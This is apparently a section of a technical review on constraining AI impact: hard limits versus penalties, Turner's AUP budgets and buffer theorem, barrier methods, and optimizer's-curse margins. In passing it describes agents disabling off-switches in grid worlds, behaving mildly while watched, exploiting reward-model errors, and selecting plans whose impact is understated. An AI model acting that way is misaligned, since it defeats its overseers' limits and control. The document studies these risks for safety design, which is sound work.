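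Another argument for hard limits is accountability. If a company raises an impact limit from 60 to 90, anyone who reads the rule can see the change. Ramirez and colleagues observe that lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, and there is no stated level against which to check the result.

### Hobson's objection to a price

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, 2020) compares a hard limit on impact with a smooth penalty for an agent that chooses from a list of plans. Each plan has a utility u, its score on the task, and an impact I. Under the limit, the agent picks the plan with the highest u among those with I ≤ R. Under the penalty, it picks the plan with the highest u − I/R, which subtracts 1/R for each unit of impact. In both cases, a larger R can lead the agent to choose a plan with more impact.

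Turner preferred the smooth penalty, partly because it takes account of diminishing returns. In the post's example, mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but it pays only $25 more than mowing for three more hours of work, or about $8.33 for each extra hour. Someone who values an hour at $9 is better off mowing the lawn. An agent with a smooth penalty treats impact the same way, so it turns down a drastic plan that is only a little better than a mild one.

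In a comment under the post, Donald Hobson asked what would happen if the AI found a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The penalty would have to exceed 10⁹⁵⁰ per unit of impact to stop it, and a penalty that large would outweigh the benefit of any useful plan. Hobson thought such a plan would probably involve taking over the universe, and concluded that a constraint is better than a penalty.

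Turner replied that Hobson's plan can't exist because utility in the post lies between 0 and 1. This is a good reply if the assumption holds. Suppose catastrophe begins at an impact of 100. If the penalty is more than 0.01 per unit of impact, the total penalty for a catastrophic plan is more than 1, which exceeds the most utility any plan can gain. Doing nothing then scores higher than any catastrophic plan, however well the agent searches.

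But the same penalty rate applies to useful plans, so a plan with an impact of 10 now has to gain more than 0.1 to be worth doing. The theorem that Turner cites therefore also requires catastrophic plans to have many times the impact of reasonable ones, and reasonable plans to differ noticeably in utility. For example, if catastrophes have at least ten times the impact and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3, then a catastrophe can't become the best plan until R is at least three times the value by which some reasonable plan is best.

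Turner also thought that, as R increases, a penalty tends to lead to catastrophic plans later than a limit does. Whether it does depends on how much higher the catastrophic plan's utility is than the reasonable plan's. In every row of the table, the reasonable plan has an impact of 10 and the catastrophic plan has an impact of 100, and only their utilities change.

| Utility of the reasonable plan | Utility of the catastrophic plan | Safe values of R under a limit | Safe values of R under a price |
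|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 10 to 100 | 14 to 450 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 to 100 | none |

In the first row, catastrophe adds little utility, and the smooth penalty gives designers a much wider safe range than the hard limit does. In the second row, catastrophe adds a lot of utility, and under the penalty the agent goes directly from doing nothing to the catastrophic plan. The limit's safe range is the same in both rows because it doesn't depend on utility. Turner granted in the reply that the safety condition for a limit is "nice and simple".

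Bounding the utility also takes care. Designers could divide every score by the largest possible score, but if that is 10¹⁰⁰⁰, all ordinary plans have a utility of practically zero and the theorem's condition on reasonable plans fails. It would be better to stop rewarding the agent after a certain amount of success, such as the hundredth widget.

A problem similar to Hobson's worry arises in training language models. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings. They add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's choices have moved from those of the original model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are not especially rare, a language model can get an arbitrarily high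 reward with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the original. It does this by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model scores far too highly.

A bounded reward prevents this, which supports Turner, but the bound has to apply to each answer. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average reward does not help. They also expect that a model given a hard limit on KL divergence would use its allowance to exploit the same errors, so a limit may not work better than a penalty. The two open reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so the problem may not affect them.

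Hobson's objection holds for any objective without a known ceiling, while Turner's reply is right for a bounded objective when catastrophes have much more impact than acceptable plans but earn little more reward. A designer who relies on a smooth penalty has to establish both facts about plans that nobody has seen yet. A hard limit only requires the impact measure to rate catastrophes above the limit, so it is the safer choice for preventing them.

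### Barrier methods in practice

Engineers use barriers when a system has to stay within its limits at every step toward a solution, as well as at the end. *Box-iLQR* (2026) presents a barrier method for planning a machine's movements. Its logarithmic barrier is undefined beyond the limit, so every plan the method accepts along the way is strictly inside. Many other penalty methods can pass through forbidden plans before settling on a permitted one.

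In safe reinforcement learning, the best-known barrier method is interior-point policy optimization (IPO). *CSPO* (2026) describes IPO as adding (1/t)·log(d − J) to the agent's objective, where d is the cost budget and J is the agent's expected cost. A larger t makes the barrier more like a hard limit but also steeper near the edge. In the running example, 1/t corresponds to the weight of 50. Cutting that weight to 5 moves the agent from 53 to 85, just as a tenfold increase in its gain would. Designers who weaken the barrier to improve performance therefore also move the agent closer to the limit.

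In theory, a barrier should keep the agent within its budget, but IPO's average cost exceeded the budget in three of Ma and colleagues' four tasks. This is probably because training estimates the cost from samples and changes the policy in finite steps. If the estimate is wrong or a step is too large, the agent can cross the barrier without passing through the region where the penalty is steepest.

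Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method trains a model to be helpful while keeping a measure of harmlessness above a required level. It deliberately underestimates the remaining margin, which strengthens the barrier, and limits each step so that it shrinks no margin by more than half. They prove that, with high probability, every policy used in training stays within the limits, including the slightly altered versions the method tests to see which changes help.

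In a small artificial world with three safety requirements, a method that uses an adjustable penalty broke at least one requirement in about two thirds of training steps, while the barrier method never broke any. The best permitted reward was 5.31. The barrier method fell short of it by 0.58, and the adjustable penalty method by 0.08.

They then trained eight parameters attached to a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with simulated human judgments.

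| Method | Final helpfulness | Training steps that broke the safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 2.74 | 0% |
| Adjustable price | 2.94 | 43.5% |
| No safety requirement | 3.52 | 91.7% |

The barrier method broke no rule, but the model gave up about four fifths of its safety margin to be more helpful. The margin started at 0.89 and settled near 0.17. Chen and colleagues explain that the remaining margin depends on how precisely the method can measure it, so better measurement would allow the model to settle closer to the limit.

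### Charging for harmless effects

Any penalty that starts at the first unit of impact also applies to harmless effects, because a value-free impact measure counts them too. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a large amount of harmless oxygen and another produces a small amount of poison, the AI prefers the poison. Increasing the penalty per unit of mass only strengthens that preference until the plant shuts down.

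The penalty also discourages unexpected benefits. If the AI found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, the penalty would give it a reason not to use it. In a world where small disturbances grow, as they do in the weather, almost any action eventually changes a great deal. Lindner and colleagues expect an agent in such a world to do nothing unless the penalty is too weak to prevent harm.

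How much this matters depends on how much harm impact does below the catastrophe threshold. Suppose first that impact below 100 does no harm. A hard limit at 90 lets the agent gain 190, while a penalty of 2 per unit of impact stops it at a gain of 100, so the penalty loses nearly half of the possible benefit. Now suppose, as before, that every unit of impact does 1.5 of harm to other people. The limit then leaves a net benefit of about 55 and the penalty leaves 62.5, even though the penalty is higher than the harm it is meant to reflect. A penalty of 1.5 would do best, with a net benefit of about 67.

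Ramirez and colleagues accept a similar division. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, and penalties for things that are merely undesirable or have no clear threshold. By this standard, catastrophe calls for a constraint, and harm below the catastrophe threshold usually calls for a penalty.

Designers can combine a smooth penalty with a hard limit. With a penalty of 2 per unit of impact and a hard limit at 90, the agent in the running example stops at 25. If its gain doubles, the penalty alone would let it reach 100, but the limit stops it at 90. This combination reduces everyday harm while the penalty is high enough relative to the agent's abilities. When the penalty becomes too low, harm collects at the limit again.

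## Raising the allowance step by step

Designers have to decide how much impact to allow, whether they use a hard limit or a smooth penalty, and they usually don't know exactly where catastrophe begins. Turner's answer, proposed in 2018 and developed in 2020, is to start with an allowance so small that the agent can do almost nothing, raise it slowly, and stop as soon as the agent produces a plan that is useful enough.

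Stopping early also reduces harm that falls short of catastrophe, because a strong optimizer tends to use whatever impact it is allowed. In the running example, suppose the designers would be satisfied with a gain of 120. They raise a hard limit from zero in steps of 10 and stop at 40, where the agent gains about 126. The agent still uses its whole allowance, but that is now 40 instead of 90. If each unit of impact causes 1.5 units of harm to other people, the net benefit is about 66, compared with 55 at a limit of 90.

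### A budget counted in paperclips

To raise an allowance slowly, designers need a unit of impact small enough to be safe. Turner's 2018 version of AUP based its unit on the trivial act of making one paperclip. The designers build a device that makes a single paperclip when it receives a signal. The agent estimates how much sending the signal would change its ability to reach its auxiliary goals, and that change counts as one unit.

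The designers then choose a budget of N units, and the agent scores each plan as

u − (impact in units) / N

where u is the plan's score on the task, between 0 and 1. Because u can't exceed 1, any plan with an impact of more than N units scores worse than doing nothing. The penalty therefore works as a price of 1/N per unit and also as a hard limit at N units.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for painting a floor and nothing otherwise, and painting has an impact of 5 units. With a budget of 1 to 4 units, painting scores below zero and the agent does nothing. At 5 units the two options tie. At 6 units painting scores about 0.17, so the agent paints the floor and the designers stop raising the budget.

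Because the unit of the budget is the impact of making one paperclip, an agent could try to enlarge its budget by making paperclip production more disruptive. Turner's design therefore subtracts 1.01, more than the agent can gain from any task, from the score of any action it expects to increase the unit. The paperclip device might also have an unexpectedly large effect, so Turner suggested using the smallest nonzero impact among 50 similar acts as the unit. If that is smaller than a paperclip's true impact, the allowance just rises in smaller steps than intended.

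Turner also thought that starting small would help prevent deception. An agent with a large budget might behave mildly while people are watching. An agent with a budget of only a few units can do no better than use them well, and it has little reason to hold back so that people will trust a later version with more. This assumes that the agent doesn't care what later versions achieve. Turner expected the penalty to discourage the agent from helping later versions anyway, because it would count the resulting impact as its own.

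### The buffer theorem

In 2020 Turner, posting as TurnTrout, worked out how cautiously designers have to raise the allowance. He used the smooth penalty from the previous section, under which the agent picks the plan with the highest u − I/R, where I is the plan's impact. A larger R lowers the penalty for a given impact.

When R is small enough, the agent picks a plan with the least possible impact, which normally means doing nothing. When R is large enough, it acts as if there were no penalty. As R rises between these extremes, each new plan the agent adopts has more utility and more impact than the previous one, and it never returns to a plan it has abandoned. The designers hope that a reasonable plan appears in this sequence well before a catastrophic one.

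Suppose the agent chooses a reasonable plan by the time the impact allowance R reaches R₁, and can't choose a catastrophic one until R reaches R₂. An α-buffer is a guaranteed gap between these two allowances. The sequence is α-buffered if R₂ is at least (1 + α) times R₁. With α = 1, for example, R must at least double from R₁ before a catastrophic plan becomes possible.

The theorem, number 11 in the post, needs four estimates when utility lies between 0 and 1:

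- I_cat, the lowest impact of any catastrophic plan
- I_sat, the highest impact of any reasonable plan, ignoring plans that another plan beats on utility without having more impact
- u_low, the lowest utility the designers consider reasonable
- u_high, the highest utility in the same range

The best reasonable plan has an impact of at most I_sat. Once R reaches I_sat / (u_high − u_low), the penalty on this plan is no larger than its lead over any plan that scores below the reasonable range. The agent therefore stops choosing those plans, which gives R₁.

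A catastrophic plan can't beat doing nothing until R reaches I_cat, because before that its penalty is more than 1. Dividing this value by R₁ gives the simple test:

(I_cat / I_sat) · (u_high − u_low) ≥ 1 + α

The refined test takes into account that a catastrophic plan also has to beat the reasonable plans. It has at least I_cat − I_sat more impact than any of them, and at most 1 − u_low more utility. It therefore can't be the best plan until R reaches (I_cat − I_sat) / (1 − u_low). The test becomes:

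((I_cat − I_sat) / I_sat) · (u_high − u_low) / (1 − u_low) ≥ 1 + α

Turner's example from the previous section has an impact ratio of at least 10, and its reasonable plans range in utility from 0.4 to 0.7. If reasonable plans have an impact of at most 10 and catastrophes at least 100, R₁ is about 33. By the simple test, the earliest possible catastrophe is at R = 100, which is three times R₁, so α = 2.

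Under the refined test it is 90/0.6, or 150, which is 4.5 times as high. Turner gives α as 4.5 here, but 4.5 is the value of 1 + α, so α appears to be 3.5 under the theorem's inequality. An exercise in the same post supports this reading. With reasonable utilities from 0.5 to 0.7 and an impact ratio of 10, the left side of the refined test is 9 × 0.2/0.5 = 3.6, and Turner gives the buffer as 2.6. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since Turner thought even α = 2 was probably more than enough.

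The buffer is a ratio, so it doesn't tell designers where to start. A team that has proved a generous buffer and starts at R = 1 could cause a catastrophe on the first run if its units are large. Turner advises starting at the impact of making one paperclip and increasing R by that amount each time. A team that can also estimate the impacts themselves could start directly at R₁.

### How large each step can be

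If designers multiply R by the same factor at every step, the factor must not exceed 1 + α. In Turner's example, the range between R₁ and the earliest possible catastrophe runs from about 33 to 150. If R starts at 2, multiplying by ten takes it from 20 to 200 and skips the range, while doubling takes it from 32 to 64, which is inside the range.

The running example has a narrower range. When the agent is penalized at a constant rate p per unit of impact, it chooses an impact of 100/p² and gains 200/p.

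| Price per unit | Impact the agent chooses | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 |

Halving the penalty per unit of impact from 2 to 1 raises the impact from 25 to 100, where catastrophe begins. If the designers need a gain of 120, the penalty rate can be at most about 1.67, so the safe and useful rates lie between 1 and 1.67. Halving the rate skips this range because it doubles R, which would need a buffer of 1, and the range has a buffer of only about 0.67. Cutting the rate by 10% at a time instead takes it from 2 to 1.8 and then to 1.62, where the agent gains 123 with an impact of 38.

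Lowering the penalty weight in equal steps is risky because each step is a larger proportional cut than the one before. A team that starts at 100 and subtracts 1 each time first cuts the weight by 1%, but the step from 2 to 1 cuts it by 50%. Lindner and colleagues warn that other common tuning methods can overshoot in the same way. Equal steps in R become proportionally smaller as R grows, so Turner's one-paperclip increments are proportionally smallest when R is large, which is when caution matters most. Raising a hard limit by 10 units can never raise the maximum measured impact by more than 10.

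### Why catastrophes might be far away

The theorem is useful only if catastrophic plans have many times the impact of reasonable ones. Turner expects this because of the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that agents with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because they seek power.

The argument is that an agent usually has little reason to do people great harm, unless hurting them is its goal or would make it better able to achieve its goal. An agent that makes paperclips could make far more of them if it controlled the electricity grid and nobody could switch it off. But these steps would also help it achieve almost any other goal, so AUP would assign them a very large impact. Making one paperclip machine slightly more efficient would barely change the agent's ability to achieve other goals. If most catastrophes involve gaining power and most useful work doesn't, AUP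 will usually assign catastrophes a much larger impact than useful work. Naiff and Goel similarly see it as a bonus that attainable utility methods give an agent a reason not to amass power or improve itself.

Turner also guessed that modest success needs little power. An agent might go from 50% to 90% of the best possible result by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Going from 90% to 99% would probably require taking power away from people. On this view, designers who stop at a good but imperfect result avoid the plans most likely to be dangerous.

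The conjecture is about what most agents have a reason to do, so it doesn't cover every catastrophe. Suppose an agent that runs a city's water supply saves money by skipping a treatment step and poisons thousands of people. The agent has gained almost no power, and its abilities might change very little, in which case AUP would assign the plan a low impact. A single plan like this lowers I_cat for the whole theorem, however much impact the other catastrophes have.

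### What narrows the gap

The width of the buffer depends strongly on how much more impact catastrophes have. The table uses Turner's range of reasonable utilities, 0.4 to 0.7, and varies only the impact ratio.

| Impact of catastrophes relative to reasonable plans | α from the simple test | α from the refined test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 | 3.5 |
| 5 times | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 times | 0.2 | 0.5 |
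| 3 times | no guarantee | no guarantee |

At a ratio of 5, designers who rely on the refined test can still double R at each step. At a ratio of 3, the theorem does not guarantee a gap, although one may exist. A narrow range of reasonable utilities also weakens the guarantee. If reasonable plans at a ratio of 10 differ in utility by 0.15 instead of 0.3, the simple test gives only α = 0.5.

Some useful plans have a large impact themselves. In an example from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, people ask an AI to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact AI would refuse, because saving the planet changes a great deal. Even a small task could have large effects if news that an AI had done it influenced economic policy or the development of AI. A commenter on Turner's 2018 proposal raised a similar concern about the paperclip unit. If every action other than making the paperclip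 slightly changed the chance that people would switch the agent off, all useful actions might need a much larger budget than one would estimate from the unit.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest allowing the desired effect without raising the allowance for everything else. In the asteroid case, one AI calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and another calculates the vertical one. The designers make each AI optimize only for the situation where the other was never switched on. In that situation the laser misses, so each AI can give the correct coordinate and still have a low impact by its own measure. People then combine the two coordinates and hit the asteroid. This works only if neither AI can observe that the other is active, so it doesn't suit robots that move around and see each other.

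A wide gap also leaves room for plans that are harmful but not catastrophic. Suppose the agent can choose among three plans besides doing nothing:

| Plan | Utility | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 0.7 | 10 |
| Harmful | 0.95 | 30 |
| Catastrophic | 1 | 100 |

The reasonable plan becomes the best at R ≈ 14, and the harmful plan replaces it at R = 80. The catastrophic plan isn't the best until R = 1,400. With Turner's estimates, the refined test rules out catastrophe up to R = 150, so a team might choose R = 100 as a comfortable value. The agent would then carry out the harmful plan. A team that raised R slowly and stopped at the first useful plan would get the reasonable one.

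Raising R slowly doesn't help if the harmful plan's impact is low enough. With an impact of 12 instead of 30, it becomes the best plan at R ≈ 13 and the reasonable plan is never the best, so the first useful plan the team sees is the harmful one. According to the theorem, some reasonable plan will be the best before any catastrophe, but here none is. That part of the theorem therefore seems to need the assumption that no plan outside the reasonable range combines high utility with such low impact. Value-free impact measures make this hard to ensure, as the chemical plant example shows.

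### Early experiments

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reported the first experiments relevant to this procedure in *Conservative Agency*, an early version of the AUP paper. They trained agents with different values of λ in the five grid worlds described earlier. Lowering λ weakens the penalty on impact, just as raising R does.

Each agent practiced for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps. It moved at random for the first 4,000 and then usually took the action it rated highest. By default it had 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67. The agent earned 1 for completing its task. The researchers also kept a separate performance score that the agent never saw, and they subtracted 2 from it if the agent caused the side effect they were testing for. They averaged performance over 50 trials.

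In the worlds with a goal, agents with λ above 1 never finished the task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and left them unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so the penalty fraction was 1 and finishing was worth 1 − λ, which was negative. In the world where an agent could wedge a crate into a corner, the side effect returned when λ was small. Turner and colleagues concluded that designers can apparently lower λ until the agent does its job, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough.

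The results fit the procedure but don't test it fully, because the researchers trained separate agents at different settings instead of loosening the penalty on a single agent as it worked. The useful range also began at the same value, λ = 1, in each world with a goal, because every task gave a reward of 1 and finishing it always made the agent lose all its auxiliary goals. A real task is unlikely to give designers such a clear starting point.

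The off-switch world had no useful range of λ for the agents that learned by trial and error. An agent could reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the right behavior was to accept being switched off. These agents did this only when λ was above 1. A designer who lowered λ until the agent completed its task would therefore have seen it go straight from inactivity to disabling the switch. Agents that compared outcomes nine steps ahead passed the test at the default λ. Turner later reported that, with a redesigned penalty, an agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. So the width of the safe range can depend heavily on the details of the impact measure.

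In the larger worlds based on the Game of Life, Turner and colleagues changed λ in the opposite direction, raising it steadily during training from 0.001 to a default of 0.1. This let the agent learn its task before learning to avoid side effects. If λ was too large, the agent didn't have time to adapt and avoided the penalty by doing nothing. This schedule is reasonable in a simulation, where early damage has no real consequences, but with a dangerous agent in the real world it would allow the most harm at the start.

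More recently, Overman and Bayati tuned an AUP-style penalty while agents were in use, and violation rates ended up close to the permitted target. However, they consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

### The temptation to keep going

The procedure depends on people stopping once the agent is useful. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2018 that greedy reasoning would lead people to abuse it. If a budget of 40 units produces good results, somebody will want to try 50.

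In the running example, the temptation to raise the limit persists because each increase still adds to the gain. Raising a hard limit from 40 to 50 adds about 15, and raising it from 80 to 90 adds about 11. The next step, from 90 to 100, adds about 10 and causes a catastrophe. Because the gains shrink smoothly, a team that watches only the agent's performance gets no warning. People who profit from the gain but don't bear the harm have a reason to approve every step.

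Turner accepted the objection but saw no better option, because there seemed to be no robust, automatic way to find the lowest level of impact that is both useful and safe without relying on human values. Turner thought a design with no adjustable budget would be worse, since nobody would know beforehand how much impact it allowed. Raising the budget step by step at least lets designers learn from what they observe.

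This is a good argument for raising the budget gradually instead of guessing once, but it doesn't show that people will stop in time. Designers can make stopping more likely by deciding before the first run what result would be good enough, and by letting someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's gains decide whether to raise the budget. Turner also acknowledged that nobody knows which new plans another unit of budget will allow until the agent has it. Designers can lower the budget after a disappointing result, but that won't undo irreversible harm.

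## Safety margins when the impact measure is wrong

Even designers who raise an agent's allowance carefully have to set an upper limit, and most would set it some way below their best estimate of the catastrophe threshold. The gap between the two is the safety margin. In the running example, a limit of 90 leaves a margin of 10.

If the impact measure is accurate, an agent with a safety margin still causes as much impact as its lower limit allows. Reducing the limit from 90 to 80 only shrinks the agent's budget, and the boundary theorem applies to both limits. Ten agents with the same task would each cause 80 units of impact under the lower limit, with no reason to stop at 50.

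A margin can still be worth having, because less impact usually means less harm. If each unit of impact causes 1.5 units of harm to other people, as before, lowering the limit from 90 to 60 reduces harm by more than it reduces gain.

Designers usually add a safety margin because the impact measure is sometimes wrong. A margin of two standard deviations can be far too small when an optimizer chooses which measurement the designers rely on, even though it sounds generous for a single measurement.

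### The optimizer's curse

When people choose the best of several options using imperfect estimates, the winner tends to be worse than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their simplest example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent, correct on average and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest introduces a bias, because the highest of three such estimates averages 0.85 while the option it describes is worth zero.

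The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, because luck then has less influence on which one is chosen. But it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the figure for expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. Among equally good options, the largest error averages about 1.0 standard deviations with four options, 1.8 with 16, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million. The common approximation √(2 ln K) for K options is rough, giving 3.7 instead of 3.2 for 1,000 options.

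Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. With 16 reused questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

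### How a limit favors understated impact

Under an impact limit, measurement errors matter most when they make a plan look milder than it is. Suppose the limit is 90, the impact measure's errors have a standard deviation of 5, and a plan has a true impact of 95. The plan passes only if the measure understates its impact by at least 5 units, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, the average understatement is 7.6 units, so the plan appears to have an impact of about 87 and looks safe.

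Suppose the agent finds 1,000 plans that all score exactly 90 on the impact measure, and the measure's errors are independent and normally distributed. The agent gains more from plans with higher true impact, so it chooses the plan whose impact the measure understates most. The largest of 1,000 errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, or about 16 units. The chosen plan therefore has a true impact of about 106, which is past the catastrophe threshold despite the designers' margin of 10. With a million plans, the largest error averages 4.86 standard deviations, and the true impact is about 114.

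Spot checks would probably miss this. Each of the 1,000 plans has only a 2.3% chance of a true impact above 100, so a designer who investigated ten at random would find none above 100 about 79% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that plans with a true impact somewhat above 90 are about as common as plans somewhat below it. If the higher-impact plans are more common, a measurement of 90 is more likely to be too low. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what was known beforehand. For example, if the true impacts of all the agent's plans average 120 with a standard deviation of 20, the best estimate for a plan measured at 90 is about 92.

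That correction barely helps here, because it treats all plans measured at 90 alike, but the agent picks the one with the highest gain, and the gain contains information about the error. A typical plan with an impact of 90 gains 190, while the plan with an impact of 106 gains 206. An unusually high gain for a given measured impact is therefore a warning sign, although in a real task it might just mean that the agent has found a clever plan.

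Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, apply the optimizer's curse directly to constraints. They study how to choose a strategy under a limit, such as a treatment plan with a limit on the total number of treatments. A simple rule picks the strategy with the best estimated outcome among those whose estimated average total is within the limit. Even if every estimate of the total is unbiased, the strategies that pass are disproportionately those whose total was underestimated.

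The test used a simulation of sepsis patients, in which the true costs could be computed. With estimates off by 15%, the strategy chosen by the simple rule had a true average cost above the budget in 18.7% of cases at one tight budget and 4.1% at a loose one. Across budgets, the overrun rate rose from 4.6% with seven candidate strategies to 8.0% with 21.

When Kim and Jang added noise only to the estimated benefits, overruns fell from 12.8% to 6.3%, because the rule no longer reliably picked the strategy at the edge of the budget. A limit that holds for an agent with poor estimates of its gains may therefore fail for one that knows them exactly. Adding noise only to the costs raised overruns to 14.0%.

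### When large errors are not rare

Normally distributed errors require smaller margins than power-law errors because very large errors almost never occur. Under a power law, the chance of an error larger than t falls only as a power of t, such as 1/t³. The table compares the two distributions, each with a 2.3% chance that the measure understates a plan's impact by more than 10 units. The margins are large enough that the chance of any catastrophic plan passing the limit is at most 1%.

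| Catastrophic plans the agent considers | Margin with normal errors | Margin with power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 100 | 19 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | 1,315 |

For one plan, the two kinds of error look almost the same. With a thousand times as many plans, the margin for normal errors grows by a few units, while the margin for this power law grows tenfold because it is proportional to the cube root of the number of plans. By 1,000 plans, the power-law margin is larger than the catastrophe threshold, so no impact limit is low enough.

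El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove related results about selection. In their model a measure M equals the true goal G plus an error, and somebody keeps only the options with the highest M. Except in their worst case, they assume that the error is independent of G. They then examine how M and G are related among the options that remain:

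- With normal errors and a normally distributed goal, the correlation falls toward zero, but extremely slowly.
- If the goal is bounded and the errors are exponential, the correlation reaches zero at a certain strictness, and stricter selection stops helping.
- If the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, the correlation becomes negative. Stricter selection first improves the goal and then makes it worse, until the selected options are no better on average than unselected ones.

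An impact limit is a selection of this kind, with low measured impact as M and low true impact as G. The power-law result therefore implies that as designers tighten the limit, fewer dangerous plans pass, but they can make up a growing share of the permitted plans, because a very strict limit mostly admits plans with very large measurement errors.

High average accuracy doesn't rule this out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. An agent that picks one plan out of thousands is far more selective than that.

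Their worst case drops the independence assumption. The error still averages zero and has the same variance for every outcome, but large errors become more common as the true outcome gets worse. Selecting hard enough on the measure then makes the expected outcome worse without limit. An impact measure could plausibly behave this way, because designers can check it against mild plans but have few catastrophic ones to learn from. Manheim and Garrabrant describe how this happens when people fit a simple relationship to ordinary cases and leave out terms that are small in those cases but can dominate in extreme ones.

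### Errors that plans share

The figure of 106 assumes that the errors for the 1,000 plans are independent. If the impact measure had the same error for every plan, the agent could not find one whose impact was understated more than the rest. The chosen plan would then have a 2.3% chance of exceeding 100, the same as a plan picked at random.

Real errors are probably partly shared between plans and partly specific to each one. In Hu and Tang's experiments, candidates shared part of their error because the loop compared them all with the same current instruction on the same questions. The part specific to each candidate made up roughly 44% to 60% of the error variance. If half the variance is shared in the 1,000-plan example, the worst plan's true impact still averages about 101.5 and exceeds the threshold about two-thirds of the time.

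Shared errors pose a different danger because choosing plans more carefully doesn't remove them. If the measure leaves out a whole kind of harm, it understates the impact of every plan that causes that harm, and averaging many measurements doesn't correct the error. The agent may also find the family of plans whose impact is most understated and choose only from that family.

Kim and Jang tested the effect of a shared error by making every cost estimate too low. They used a stricter rule that permitted a strategy only if its estimated chance of exceeding the budget was at most 20%. When the estimates were 10% too low, the rule never selected a strategy whose true average cost was over the budget. It did so 0.7% of the time when they were 30% too low, 9.2% at 40% and 33.1% at 50%. A margin can therefore protect against a moderate shared error but fail quite suddenly as the error grows.

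The stricter rule's outcomes were 9.3 to 26.6 percentage points worse than those of the best strategy with an average cost within the budget, compared with 1.4 to 3.5 points for the simple rule. Much of the stricter rule's gap comes from avoiding chance overruns, which happen even when the cost estimates are exact.

### Margins that shrink as the agent learns

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent often has to learn what is dangerous while it acts. Its estimates are poor at first and improve with experience, so a natural approach is to start with a wide safety margin and narrow it over time. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) analyzes a method of this kind for constrained Markov decision processes.

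The FlexDOME method uses a margin that shrinks roughly as t^(−1/6), where t is the number of episodes so far, so halving the margin takes about 64 times as many episodes. Some of the learning errors shrink this slowly, and a margin that shrank faster would eventually be too small to cover them.

Zuo and colleagues add up every violation without letting safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. They prove that, with high probability, this total stays nearly constant however long training continues. With earlier methods that also guarantee a good final policy, the total could grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes.

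In each episode, the optimizer loses reward roughly in proportion to the safety margin. Over T episodes, these losses add up to about T^(5/6), while the best achievable rate is √T. Ignoring constants, the total loss after a million episodes is 100,000, compared with 1,000 at the best achievable rate.

Part of the proof also bounds how much gain the designers can lose by adding a fixed margin. They can mix the best permitted policy with just enough of a very safe one to leave the margin below the limit. In the running example, doing nothing has no impact and no gain, so a margin of 10 below a limit of 90 can reduce the gain by at most a ninth, or about 21. The actual loss is 11, because returns diminish.

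The experiments support the approach but not the size of the theorem's margin. Zuo and colleagues multiplied that margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative, and violations in small simulated worlds still stayed near zero. The guarantee also allows violations early in training, which is acceptable for wear on a machine but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once. As the margin shrinks, the agent's impact moves closer to the threshold.

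A margin may also need to grow again when conditions change. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) tightens the limit whenever the forecast change in the environment is larger than changes the agent has recovered from before. In a simulation of merging traffic, this reduced violations mainly in the short periods around a change.

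### Margins computed from past errors

Designers can also set a margin directly from observed errors. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, do this for machines that must avoid obstacles while estimating their own position from incomplete, noisy measurements. They use conformal prediction, which turns a set of past errors into a bound on the next one without assuming that errors are normally distributed.

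The designers first do calibration runs in which they know the true position, and record the largest estimation error in each run. With 99 runs and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the margin is the fifth-largest of these errors. The system then treats every obstacle as larger by that margin, plus an allowance for how much the error could grow between measurements. In at least 95% of new runs, the error at the measurement times stays within the margin.

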